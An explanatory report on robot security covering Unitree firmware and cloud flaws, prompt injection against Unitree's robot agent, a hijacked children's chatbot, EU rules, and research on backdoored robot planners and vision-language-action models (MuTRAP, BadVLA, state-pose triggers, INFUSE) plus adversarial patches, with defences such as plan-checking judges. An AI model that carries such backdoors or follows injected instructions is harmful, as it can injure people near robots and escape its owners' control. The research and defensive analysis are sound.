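VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists the UniBLEed Bluetooth flaw as affecting G1 EDU firmware up to version 1.5.2. Paganini says the attack works on any G1 in Bluetooth range, but Unitree sells the G1 and the G1 EDU as separate models, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Nobody had confirmed that the new flaws affected Unitree's other robots.

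### What root access gives an attacker

Laflamme demonstrated root access to the G1 and writes that an attacker with that access could spy through the robot's cameras and microphones, make it say obscene things in public, replace its onboard AI models and tamper with its perception and movement. The attacker could also "disable collision detection and other safety checks" on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), or walk it off the premises.

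No safeguard in the AI model can prevent this, because an attacker with root access can change the model's inputs, replace the model or bypass it. For example, if the model blocks a command to walk towards a child, the attacker can bypass the model and make the robot walk anyway.

Running the model in a data centre wouldn't help much, because the model would still get pictures from the robot and send commands through the robot's computer. A safety program on that computer is equally exposed. A separate controller that limits the motors' force could still work, and so could a switch that cuts their power, although a humanoid may fall over when its motors stop.

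*Defending the Robotic Brain*, a blog post by the security company VicOne, makes the same point about securely trained models. Checking a model for backdoors is useful, but an intruder with root access can replace the model after the check.

Model safeguards matter more before the takeover, because attackers can gain control of the robot through its agent. At the 2025 congress of the CCC, a German hackers' association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao described how they used prompt injection on the AI agent in Unitree's robots to take over the underlying machine. A model that didn't follow the injected instructions might have stopped that attack. It could not have protected against another flaw they reported, in Unitree's cloud management service, which let them reach any G1 connected to the internet.

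A hijacked robot can also be a base for attacks on other computers. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), researchers ran an AI agent for security work on a G1 and had it map the manufacturer's cloud services and prepare an attack on them. They also found that the robot sent audio, images, spatial data and motor data to outside servers without its owner's explicit consent. An intruder who breaks into those servers may be able to get this data without breaking into the robot.

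Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that anyone who found a public web interface could use it without logging in to see the locations of Go1 robot dogs, an older Unitree product, and watch live video from those online. An attacker could also take full control of a dog if its owner had never changed the default password on its computer.

### From one robot to the next

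The UniPwn researchers called their attack "wormable", meaning a hijacked robot could find and hijack others by itself. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* quotes them as saying it could create "a robot botnet that spreads without user intervention". A botnet is a group of hijacked machines under an attacker's control. AHA! imagines an attacker seizing one robot at a hostage scene or a bomb disposal and walking it towards others.

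Laflamme made the same claim about UniBLEed and tested it on two G1 robots in one room. A test on two robots can show that the attack spreads from one to the other, but not that it would spread further.

Whether it keeps going depends on how many new robots each hijacked one takes over. A simple estimate is

R = k × p

where k is the number of vulnerable robots that come within range of a hijacked one and p is the chance of taking over each. The outbreak tends to grow if R is above 1 and to die out if it is below 1. In a warehouse where each robot passes four others and the attack works half the time, R is 2, and five rounds of spreading could turn one hijacked robot into 32 new ones in the last round alone. In a home with one robot and none next door, R is zero. Laflamme's test shows that p is more than zero in one room, but gives no estimate for a busy site with walls, moving machines and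 different firmware versions.

A robot hijacked through UniPwn already had the key to all the others, so Unitree had no central service it could switch off to stop an outbreak. The UniBLEed attack needed a new key from Unitree's cloud for each robot, so when Unitree added the missing ownership check, it broke the spreading method that Laflamme had tested, even on robots with old firmware.

A researcher at the Swiss university ZHAW said in an interview about the 2025 Bluetooth flaw that it did not affect the university's G1 because they don't use Bluetooth. The researcher added that the situation would be very different for a product in people's homes. Turning Bluetooth off is only a partial defence, since Laflamme's chatbot flaw worked over the local network.

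### Repairs in the cloud and on the robot

Unitree handled the two disclosures differently. The UniPwn researchers first wrote to the company on 14 May 2025. According to AHA!'s timeline, Unitree replied on 20 July that a fix might take years, but PC Gamer quoted the researchers as saying they received no acknowledgement or timetable. They published their findings on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon, IEEE RAS reported. But on 7 October, AHA! found that recent updates had not fixed the flaw it had disclosed.

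Laflamme reported the cloud flaw in May 2026. Unitree added the ownership check between 1 July and 6 August, before the details became public. The company paid Laflamme at least $5,000, and Laflamme praised the collaboration.

Unitree took longer to address the flaws on the robot itself. When The Hacker News published its report on 28 August, Unitree had not publicly identified a firmware version that fixed them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that on 1 September Unitree released version 1.5.5.0, which is supposed to block the attack, but that Laflamme has not checked it.

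The cloud fix doesn't fully protect robots that still run the old firmware. Anyone whose account is linked to the robot can still get the key, and anyone who obtained it before the fix still has it. These people could include a former owner whose account the buyer never unlinked, or a lab member who has since left.

An update may also fail on a robot that an attacker already controls. Makris told Red Hot Cyber that an attacker could use the 2025 exploit to stop owners from updating the firmware. Since root access includes control of the update software, the attacker could presumably also make the robot report an update that never happened. An owner who suspects an intrusion needs a way to reinstall the software without relying on what is already installed.

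Researchers have continued to find flaws in Unitree's products after an earlier one was fixed. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) described two ways to take control of the Go2 robot dog. One worked on firmware version 1.1.7, and the other targeted the same component in version 1.1.11 by altering action blocks stored in the owner's phone app. In both demonstrations, pressing a button on the dog's controller started the attacker's program, so the attack could still be used later.

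In May, Posch's *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (2026) reported that Benn Jordan had run commands on a Unitree robot dog through its Wi-Fi password field, the same kind of mistake as in UniPwn. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another critical command-injection flaw in the Go2, rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity. An agent running on such a robot needs the manufacturer to keep releasing fixes for as long as people use the robot.

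A flaw in Shark's robot vacuums shows how quickly a central repair can work. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., each vacuum connected to Amazon's cloud with a digital certificate, a file that proves a device's identity. A researcher known as tokay0 found that someone could use a certificate taken from one vacuum to send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same cloud region. As with Unitree's cloud, the service verified an identity but gave it too many permissions.

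The researcher bought two vacuums and used one's certificate to control the other. On models with the right hardware, this gave access to the live camera, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. More than 1.5 million serial numbers were visible in one cloud region over 24 hours, and about 674,000 of those devices sent a reply associated with the command feature. There is no public evidence that criminals hijacked any of them. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, fixed the permissions in its cloud by 20 July 2026, so owners did not need to install anything.

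The Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces and security teams use, had no such repair. Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, described three serious flaws in version 5.5.0 of its controller app. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without a login, watch its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop. A modified app could join a live session without the operator noticing. An attacker on the network could also lock out the real operator, which removes the usual fallback of having a human take over from a faulty agent.

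INCIBE wrote that "no solution has been reported at this time". The manufacturer, Ghost Robotics, may have a fix it hasn't announced, but users can't rely on that. Their best protection in the meantime is to keep strangers off the robot's network.

An attacker has to be on the Vision 60's network to use these flaws, whereas the Shark flaw could be used remotely against many homes at once. A central service lets an attacker reach many devices, but it also lets the manufacturer protect all of them with one change.

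The Eiliko, a small talking robot for children and adults, relied on a central service that was open to outsiders. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that the researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active Eiliko. The data included more than 31,000 children's profiles.

Azdoufal also changed the memory of a reporter's robot and how its language model responded. The robot then told the reporter that their parents had died in a car crash and that the Earth was flat. Because Azdoufal was still working through the model, some of its safeguards still worked, and the robot advised against getting into a stranger's car. In a later test, it gave sexually explicit orders anyway. Azdoufal believes an attacker could have altered all 68,000 robots at once, but the demonstration involved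 only one.

### What the robot vulnerability database counts

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community launched an open database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises its first analysis, which used data up to 16 November:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
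| Robot flaws attackable over a network with no login or user action | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaws with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws that could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's judgement | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only 8 of the 1,134 flaws required an attacker to touch the hardware. Another 229 presumably required some existing access to the machine's software, such as a user account. The 79.1% figure for flaws that work at a distance covers drones and AI software as well as robots. The 65.5% figure, which covers only robots and uses a stricter test, is still worrying.

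The figure for fixes is harder to interpret, because a flaw without a confirmed fix may still be open, or the manufacturer may have fixed it without saying so. Unitree released firmware in September 2026, for example, but someone has to test it before anyone can be sure that it works. For AI software, 90% of the records had confirmed fixes. Some of that difference may reflect how openly software developers publish their changes, rather than how often robot makers repair their products.

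The number of catalogue entries also does not measure how many robots are affected or how many attacks have occurred. VicOne links four entries to UniPwn, while INCIBE's advisory on the Vision 60 covers three. A flaw in a popular vacuum may affect a million homes, but it counts once, the same as a flaw in a laboratory prototype used in a single room.

The number of records for a product depends partly on who examined it. Laflamme and a colleague had to pool their money to buy a Go2 to attack. An expensive industrial robot may have few known flaws because fewer researchers have examined it. In *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, an online discussion about an earlier database, apparently from 2019, a robotics developer argued that official records contained few robot flaws because people hadn't submitted them. Another contributor quoted the official catalogue's explanation that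 its entries leave out risk, impact and fixes, which a separate database could add.

VicOne, which helped build the new database, also has a commercial interest, because it sells security products and services. It calls the community behind the database "vendor-neutral", but researchers from its laboratory organised the group's conference event, according to the group's description on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests. VicOne's interest doesn't make the counts wrong, but the judgement about physical safety leaves more room for opinion than a count of network flaws does.

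These totals don't measure how often criminals attack robots. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) shows that the UniBLEed Bluetooth flaw was not on the US government's list of flaws that attackers have exploited. OffSeq marks the October flaw in the Go2 as not known to be exploited. Both reports are mildly reassuring, but a robot may keep no useful record of an intrusion, and an attacker with root access can delete any records it does keep.

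Strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in homes in several US cities, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. They drove the robots around, chased pets and shouted obscenities through the speakers until the owners turned the machines off. These intruders wanted attention, but one who only watched through the camera might have gone unnoticed, so the known cases are probably a poor guide to the total.

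### European rules on updates, attacks and dangerous machines

Half the robot records lack a confirmed fix. The European Union is making fixes a legal duty through its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. The act also applies to foreign manufacturers that sell in the EU, and it takes effect in stages.

The reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send a fuller notice within 72 hours of learning of the attack, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The duty also covers products sold before it began. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents in a similar way, but have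 longer to submit the final report.

This duty would not have applied to UniPwn, UniBLEed or the Shark flaw, even if it had begun earlier. It applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious person has used a flaw without the owner's permission, and researchers carried out the known attacks. The Go2 flaw listed in October 2026 came after the duty began, but it has no known exploitation either. Hijackings like those of the Ecovacs devices would require a report today. The EU's reports should eventually give a better picture of real attacks than a list of disclosed flaws does, but they will cover only attacks that manufacturers discover.

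The Act's product rules apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, protect them against unauthorised access and set secure defaults. They will also have to fix flaws without delay and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Under these rules, a manufacturer would find it hard to defend using the same key on every robot or replying that a fix might take years.

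The rules also cover a manufacturer's cloud service if the product needs it for one of its functions. This matters for UniBLEed because the missing ownership check was in Unitree's cloud, not in the robot. The rules would probably also cover the services behind Shark's vacuums and the Eiliko.

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires new machines to be designed so that connecting another device, directly or remotely, does not create a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of changes to that software. If an attacker couldn't erase this evidence, it could help investigators establish whether someone had switched off a robot's collision detection.

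The table shows how the rules would probably apply if companies sold new robots with the same flaws in the EU after both laws take full effect.

| Case | Cyber Resilience Act's product rules | Machinery Regulation's corruption rule |
|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | Covered | Covered where the flaw could make the robot dangerous |
| UniBLEed | Covered, including the cloud service | Covered where the flaw could make the robot dangerous |
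| Shark vacuums | Covered, including the cloud service | Excluded as household appliances |
| Vision 60 | Excluded if made exclusively for defence or national security | Excluded if specially designed for military or police use |
| Eiliko | Covered, including the cloud service | Little relevance, since the harm came from speech and leaked data |

The Vision 60 is therefore the least certain case, although it is the only one of the five with no reported fix. A manufacturer that sells the same model to private security firms would find it harder to argue that the robot is exclusively for defence. The Machinery Regulation also excludes machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories, but that exclusion probably wouldn't cover a humanoid sold as a general platform to many universities and companies.

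Neither law can guarantee that a robot has no flaws, because a manufacturer may sell it in good faith and learn of a memory error a year later. The duty to repair the error is the more useful protection in that case, but the Act's product rules exclude most robots already in use. They apply to products sold before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them after that date.

Since August 2025, older EU rules for radio equipment have required many internet-connected devices to avoid harming networks and to protect personal data, but they don't include the Act's long-term duty to provide updates. Unitree has shipped more than 37,000 robots worldwide, according to Activant Capital. Owners in Europe will mostly depend on the company to keep responding as it did to Laflamme in 2026, rather than as it did to the UniPwn researchers a year earlier.

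## Robot planners trained to misbehave when they meet a trigger

A robot with sound firmware may still run an AI model that someone altered before the owner received it. Researchers at Binghamton University in New York trained a robot arm's planner to misbehave when an instruction ended with a particular word. When they told the arm to serve an apple and added that word, it picked up a toy knife to cut a toy hand. They presented the attack, called MuTRAP, and a defence called PROTEA at the robotics conference IROS in 2026.

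### A harmful plan in a small add-on

Given a request to cut an apple, a planner produces steps such as putting the apple on a board and finding a knife (DeGeurin, 2026, *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*). *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) attacks planners in which a general-purpose language model runs on a server and each robot adds a soft prompt to its requests. A soft prompt is a short block of numbers that steers the model towards one kind of work, such as kitchen tasks. Training adjusts these numbers and leaves the model unchanged.

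A robot maker might get the soft prompt, or the data to train it, from an outside supplier. A dishonest supplier can take some of the training examples, add a trigger word to each request and replace the correct plan with a harmful one. Training then looks for the soft prompt P that achieves

min over P of E[ L(F(P, x), y) ] + E[ L(F(P, x + τ), y*) ]

In this formula, x is a request, y the correct plan, τ the trigger and y* the attacker's plan. F is the unchanged language model, E is the average over the training examples, and L is the loss, which is low when the model gives the plan in the example. The first term keeps the loss low on clean requests, and the second trains the model to produce the attacker's plan whenever the trigger is present.

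The large language model in the paper is not compromised, although news reports say it is. A robot maker who checked only that model would find nothing wrong.

The researchers also had a program learn which pairs of tokens (words or parts of words) work well as triggers, which helps when an attacker wants many triggers. With ten triggers taken mostly at random, the least reliable one had an attack success rate of 86.7%, and unrelated words set off the attack 71.6% of the time. The model had apparently learned to treat almost any extra word as a trigger. With ten learned triggers, the least reliable one had a success rate of 97.5%, and unrelated words set off the attack only 2.5% of the time.

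### Seven models and a toy hand

Al Nahian and colleagues trained soft prompts for seven models on household tasks, with two triggers each. The models were GPT2-Large, GPT-J-6B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two small DeepSeek-R1 models. The attack success rate ranged from 97.3% to 100% across all models and triggers. In a separate experiment, one trigger led to a plan to cut a hand and another led to a plan to put a cat on a hot stove, each with a success rate of 99.1%.

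These rates count steps instead of whole trials, so a plan that finds and picks up a knife but never cuts the hand scores two-thirds. Because the results are so close to 100%, counting whole trials would not change them much.

On requests without a trigger, the models avoided harmful steps at least 99.4% of the time. The paper calls this measure "clean data accuracy", but a plan can be harmless and still fail, so the researchers also ran plans from five of the models in VirtualHome, a household simulator. The models' average completion rates across six tasks ranged from 37% to 69% without the backdoor and from 45% to 71% with it. Results on individual tasks varied widely in both directions, so the small average gain probably means little, but the backdoor didn't make the planners worse overall.

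For the physical test, the team mounted an arm on a Segway base and put toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand on a table. The planner's last step was to cut the hand. *Demo Videos of MuTRAP* shows one run with the trigger and one without. The test shows that a real arm can carry out such a plan, but the paper gives no success rate for the arm. News reports give the trigger as "CF", while the paper's robot test uses the made-up word "herical".

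Patel (2026), in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*, points out that adding two letters to a request would not make an ordinary robot dangerous. The attacker must first alter the planner and then get the trigger into a request. Someone who can speak to the robot could simply order it to cut the hand, so a backdoor is most useful if the robot would refuse that order, or if the attacker can insert the trigger into someone else's request.

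The tests used small, mostly old models and no proprietary ones. In a press release, Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, called the attack practical because many robotics companies don't train their own language models. He said he hopes the work will raise awareness of the risks of "untrusted third-party AI resources" (Van Wonderen, 2026, *How AI can hijack robots to attack users*).

### Why a good test score says nothing about a backdoor

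A company would normally test a planner with ordinary requests. Those requests measure the first term of the formula, which the attacker has trained the planner to do well on. The second term affects only requests with a trigger, which the tester doesn't know.

Probability theory gives the same answer. After a test,

odds of a backdoor = odds before the test × P(score | backdoor) / P(score | no backdoor)

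If a backdoored planner is as likely as a clean one to get a given test score, that score doesn't change the odds that the planner has a backdoor. A buyer who thought there was a 1% chance of a backdoor should still think so after the planner completes a thousand test tasks, though the tests do show that it can do its job.

### Checking each step before the robot moves

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model as a judge to check the robot's plan for harm, so it doesn't need to know the trigger. The system first removes objects unrelated to the plan from its description of the home. The judge then considers one action at a time, along with the current state of the remaining objects and the actions so far. If it finds the action harmful, the robot stops. Otherwise, another call to a model predicts how the action would change the home, and the judge moves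 on to the next action.

Keeping track of the objects helps when no single step looks dangerous. In the team's robot demonstration, the arm puts medicine in a box and later throws the box away. Throwing away an empty box would be fine, so the judge has to track what is inside.

The researchers tested PROTEA on plans from VirtualHome after adding harmful behaviour to them, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave or pouring detergent into a coffee maker. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method in which the judge reads the whole plan at once. The table shows the share of harmful plans each method caught and the share of its alarms that were false.

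| Judge | Whole plan: caught | Whole plan: false alarms | PROTEA: caught | PROTEA: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 9.8% | 92.4% | 19.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 3.7% | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 7.1% | 94.6% | 31.1% |

With these three judges, the more elaborate method caught no more harmful plans in practice and raised far more false alarms. For example, the judges flagged a robot for walking towards a bin, turning on a second light or throwing away clean towels. Altaweel and colleagues think a model trained to reason at length flags too many harmless actions when it sees one action at a time.

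PROTEA did help three other judges. When they read whole plans, Llama 3.3 70B caught 78.7% of the harmful ones, Mixtral 8x22B 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%. Checking step by step raised these rates substantially, even on the hardest plans. All the judges did worst on plans that led to the loss of valuables, such as keys or a phone. Patel quotes Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, as calling the defence "reasonably accurate", which is a fair description of its detection but understates its false alarms.

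False alarms would be a much bigger problem in a home, because almost every plan there is harmless. If half the test plans were harmful, Grok-3-mini's results would mean that PROTEA stopped about 43% of the harmless ones, and the simpler method about 7%. Even at 7%, a robot that made a thousand plans, one of them harmful, would stop about 70 harmless ones.

The judge in PROTEA's published algorithm does not receive the owner's request. This keeps the trigger word away from the judge, but it also withholds relevant context, such as the owner having asked the robot to throw out an old phone. The judge also needs an accurate record of the home, and checking a ten-step plan takes 20 model calls.

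The paper doesn't report a test on plans that MuTRAP produced. The plan to cut a hand is short and openly violent, so a good judge would probably catch it. An attacker who knew about PROTEA could train the planner to do something less obvious, such as throwing away medicine.

Other guardrails check plans against explicit rules. RoboGuard, from *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), adapts general safety rules to the robot's surroundings and rejects plans that break them. Neither system can check a VLA that produces no plan.

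### A red mug that stops the robot

The trigger for a VLA can be an object in the camera's view. *BadVLA* (2025) assumes that a customer pays an outside company to train a robot's model and that the company plants a backdoor. The company has full access to the model and trains it in two stages.

The first stage alters the part of the model that processes pictures. It minimises the average of

‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖² − α‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

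where x is a picture, x′ the same picture with the trigger added, f the altered vision component and f₀ the original. The first term keeps the processing of ordinary pictures as it was. The second pushes pictures with the trigger as far away as possible, and α sets the balance between the two. On a scale where 1 means identical direction, the similarity between the model's internal representations of a scene with and without the trigger fell from 0.98 to 0.21.

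In the second stage, the attacker freezes the vision component and trains the rest of the model on clean data, so the part that chooses movements never learns to handle the strange representations that the trigger produces. When the trigger appears, the arm starts normally, then drifts off course and fails.

The researchers tested this on OpenVLA in the LIBERO simulator, using a coloured block, a red mug and a red stick as triggers. The table gives the average task success rate over four groups of tasks with the mug as the trigger.

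| | No mug in view | Mug in view |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| Backdoored model | 96.7% | 1.3% |

A buyer could hardly tell the backdoored model from the unaltered one when the mug is absent. When the mug is present, the unaltered model still works, but the backdoored model misbehaves because its weights link the mug to harmful behavior, a link no other model has. An inspector who examined the camera image would find an ordinary mug, with no hidden text or strange pattern. An adversarial patch, by contrast, has to exploit weaknesses that an unaltered model already has.

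The backdoor also still worked despite heavy image compression and added noise. But the attacker can only make the robot fail, because *BadVLA* isn't designed to produce a particular harmful movement. The attack was tested only in simulation, where a mug always looks much the same.

### The arm's starting position as a trigger

In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested *BadVLA* on a low-cost physical robot arm. The attack made the arm fail in 54% to 76% of trials, depending on the task and the model. They attribute the trials where the attack didn't work to changes in lighting, background and viewing angle, which make a visible trigger unreliable.

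Their own attack uses the angles of the arm's six joints at the start of a task. These angles vary less than camera pictures, and the attacker doesn't have to bring in a suspicious object. The attacker needs access to the training data but not to the model. A search program tries small changes to the normal starting pose and scores each by how well it triggers failure, how little it harms ordinary performance and how far it moves the arm. The attacker then adds the chosen pose to 10% of the recordings and reverses every movement in them, so a command to go left becomes a command to go right.

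The reversal mattered. In *BadVLA*'s comparison, pairing the trigger with random movements ruined the model completely, even without the trigger. Guo and colleagues also got worse results with random movements, probably because a model can't learn a consistent rule from them.

The tests covered five models on five tasks, including opening a drawer and inserting a peg. When the arm started in the trigger pose, it failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of trials. When it started in the normal pose, the backdoored models did almost as well as clean ones. For example, π0's success rate at picking up and placing a block fell only from 100% to 96.3%.

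The main results call for caution because they don't show how often a clean model would fail from the trigger pose, the comparison that makes the mug experiment convincing. Some failures also have nothing to do with the trigger. On long simulated tasks, a backdoored model called ACT failed about 52% of the time from the normal pose and 46% from the trigger pose, so the backdoor seems to have had no effect there.

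The attacker also has to set the arm's pose. Guo and colleagues suggest that a maintenance technician could do this, since technicians have a legitimate reason to move the joints. That is plausible in a factory, although a malicious technician could damage a robot in many simpler ways. The advantage of a backdoor is that the failure looks like a model error.

Three existing defences barely helped. Removing up to 10% of the model's neurons left the attack success rate above 90%. The other two defences work on the camera images, which don't contain the trigger. Compressing the images to half quality left the success rate at 86%, and directing the model's attention to meaningful parts of the image lowered it from 90% to 89.7%.

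A later paper, *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), also builds on joint-state triggers. In this version, the model receives the same false joint reading at every step, whatever the arm is doing. An attacker would have to falsify the reading throughout the task, which takes more access than moving the arm once.

### Why further training may not help

Buyers usually train a VLA further on recordings from their own robot. This may not remove the backdoor, because the recordings don't contain the trigger and so don't train the model to respond to it differently.

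*BadVLA* tested retraining as a defence by retraining backdoored models on new groups of tasks. The lowest attack success rate afterwards was 71.2%, but the figures imply that this model still completed no tasks when the trigger was present. The paper's formula lowers the rate when a model does badly without the trigger, and this model completed only 70% of its ordinary tasks.

*Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) presents INFUSE, a backdoor attack designed to survive retraining. The attacker first retrains a clean model on several sets of tasks and measures how much each part of it changes. The attacker then trains the backdoor into only the parts that hardly changed, keeps everything else frozen and releases the model. When a buyer retrains the model, most of the change happens in other parts and, according to the paper, the backdoor remains effective.

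### Looking for a backdoor without its trigger

The obvious protection is to know where the data and weights came from, but this is difficult with robot training data. Li and colleagues note that one widely used collection combines about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions, and warn that developers often train VLAs on recordings that nobody has vetted. A digital signature can show that a file hasn't changed since the supplier signed it, but a dishonest supplier can sign a file that already contains a backdoor.

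Inspecting the data could still catch some attacks. In *State Backdoor*, a poisoned recording pairs a video of a successful movement with commands for the opposite movement. A program that compared the two might detect the mismatch, though Guo and colleagues didn't test one. This check wouldn't help a customer who receives only the finished weights. For a planner like the one in MuTRAP, the records also have to cover the soft prompt, which is tiny compared with the language model.

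**Comparing models.** Comparing the planner with a clean copy would immediately reveal that a red mug triggers the misbehavior, but only if the test included a red mug. A robot could instead run a second model from another supplier all the time and stop when the two disagree strongly. This would take about twice as much computing, and the robot might stop unnecessarily because two models without backdoors may choose different ways to pick up the same cup.

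A buyer who has the trusted original model might detect INFUSE by comparing the weights and looking for changes in parts that normal retraining leaves almost untouched. However, the attack limits the size of its changes, and a buyer who got the model only from the attacker has no original to compare it with.

Some scanners search for triggers by looking for an unusually strong link between certain words and one harmful answer. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that using many triggers would spread out this signal and make it harder to detect. Their argument is reasonable, but they didn't run the scanners against MuTRAP.

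One simple test is to add a random word to each of many ordinary requests and check for harmful plans. The paper reports that, with ten learned triggers, unrelated words set off the attack 2.5% of the time. If that rate held for a tester's words, 200 requests would produce about five harmful plans. The paper gives this rate only for 10 and 20 triggers, and an attacker with a single trigger might be harder to catch. There is no equally simple test for a VLA, since the trigger could be any object or any position of the arm.

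Plan checking avoids the search, and it could also stop a harmful plan produced by mistake. It is the most useful of these defences for a robot with a separate planner, if the judge comes from a source the attacker doesn't control and the owner can tolerate the false alarms. For a VLA, limits on speed and force can prevent some injuries, but they won't stop the robot from gently putting the block in the wrong place.

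None of these papers reports an attack outside research, and there seems to be no publicly known case of a criminal using a backdoored model against a robot. Liu and colleagues caution that the number of papers on an attack reflects researchers' interest, not how likely the attack is in practice. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because an owner whose robot dropped a block would probably blame the gripper, and few owners would have a clean copy of the model for comparison.

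## Checking a robot's camera against its joint sensors, and the defences around that check

An adversarial patch, here a printed square near a robot's workspace, can make the robot fail even if its firmware is sound and its model is clean. The patch contains no words, so a filter for written instructions doesn't detect it. A defence published in November 2026 uses the robot's joint-position measurements, which a patch can't change.

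### A printed square that bends the arm's path

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who observes the start of a task and then leaves one patch in view for the rest of it. The attacker can't alter the model or send commands to the arm, but does need information from inside the model, in particular its attention, a set of weights for how strongly each word of the instruction draws on each part of the picture.

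The attack first finds the small square of the picture that gets the most attention and puts the patch there. It then adjusts the patch's colours step by step to increase

λ₁ Σ d² + λ₂ Σ cos θ

Here d is how far the patch shifts the model's attention for an object named in the instruction, such as a bottle. θ is the angle between the arm's next movement and a direction that would bend its path sharply, so cos θ is largest when the arm moves in that direction. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance, and the sums run over the pictures the attacker has seen. The computation takes about 50 seconds on one data-centre chip.

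On long simulated tasks, the first movement after the patch appeared was usually 30 to 60 degrees off. An arm that travels 10 cm at 30 degrees off course ends up 5 cm to one side. The next picture shows the arm in the wrong place with the patch still in view, so the model has to correct its error from another corrupted picture.

When the attacker saw only the first ten pictures, OpenVLA failed 33.4% of the short "spatial" tasks and 71% of the long ones. This is consistent with errors compounding over the course of a task, although OpenVLA also fails more long tasks without an attack. Blurring or compressing the pictures hardly helped as a defence.

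For the physical test, Wang, Han and colleagues mounted a printed 18 cm patch facing the camera above a robot arm. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls, with each rate measured over 50 trials. These drops are too large to be due to chance. But the researchers didn't repeat the test with an ordinary picture of the same size, so part of the drop may have come from having any unfamiliar object in view.

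### Where the arm is and where the model finds it

An attacker may not have access to the exact model a robot uses. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) examines patches that an attacker computes on a public vision-language-action (VLA) model and then uses against private models trained from it. These patches disrupt how the model represents the robot itself. Some create features (the numbers a model computes to describe each part of an image) that resemble a robot arm, as if a second robot had entered the scene. Others weaken the features of the real arm.

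Proprioception is a robot's measurement of its own joints. The defence combines the joint angles with the manufacturer's 3D model of the arm and the camera's known position to calculate where the wrist and gripper should appear. It marks those cells on a grid laid over the picture. Then it checks which cells have robot-like features, using the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

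Here, z is the list of features for one cell, and μ is the average z for robot cells in clean pictures. The matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.

With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, a cell with a value of 70 has a D² of 4.

Suppose two features, brightness and shine, each have that average and standard deviation. Their correlation is 0.8, so brighter parts of this robot are usually shinier too. A cell with 60 for both has a D² of about 1.1, while one with 60 for brightness and 40 for shine has a D² of 10. Both cells are the same ordinary distance from the average, but a bright, dull cell is much more unusual for this robot. In practice, there are many more features, and they don't have such simple names.

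The defence also measures each cell's distance from typical background features. Cells that resemble the robot more than the background get larger weights πₖ, which add up to 1. The mismatch between the camera and the joints is then

√( Σ πₖ rₖ² )

where rₖ is the distance from cell k to the nearest cell where the arm should be. If all the weight is on the arm, the mismatch is zero. If a patch ten cells away draws 20% of the weight, it is √(0.2 × 100), or about 4.5.

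A mismatch above a set threshold raises an alarm. The defence then finds the cells outside the expected arm that contribute most to the mismatch and hides them from the model one at a time, until the mismatch is small enough or the defence reaches a limit. This lets the robot continue its task.

### Twenty attacks on a robot with a yellow duck

Wang, Xu and Li tested the defence on a real robot arm controlled by OpenVLA. The arm had to put a yellow duck into a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and in 5 of 20 with a patch in view. With the defence on, the system detected all 20 attacks, and the arm completed the task in 16 of those trials.

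The improvement from 5 to 16 is too large to be luck. The detection score of 20 out of 20 is less certain, since it is compatible with a true rate as low as 83%. The trials covered only one task and one kind of patch, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate for the real arm.

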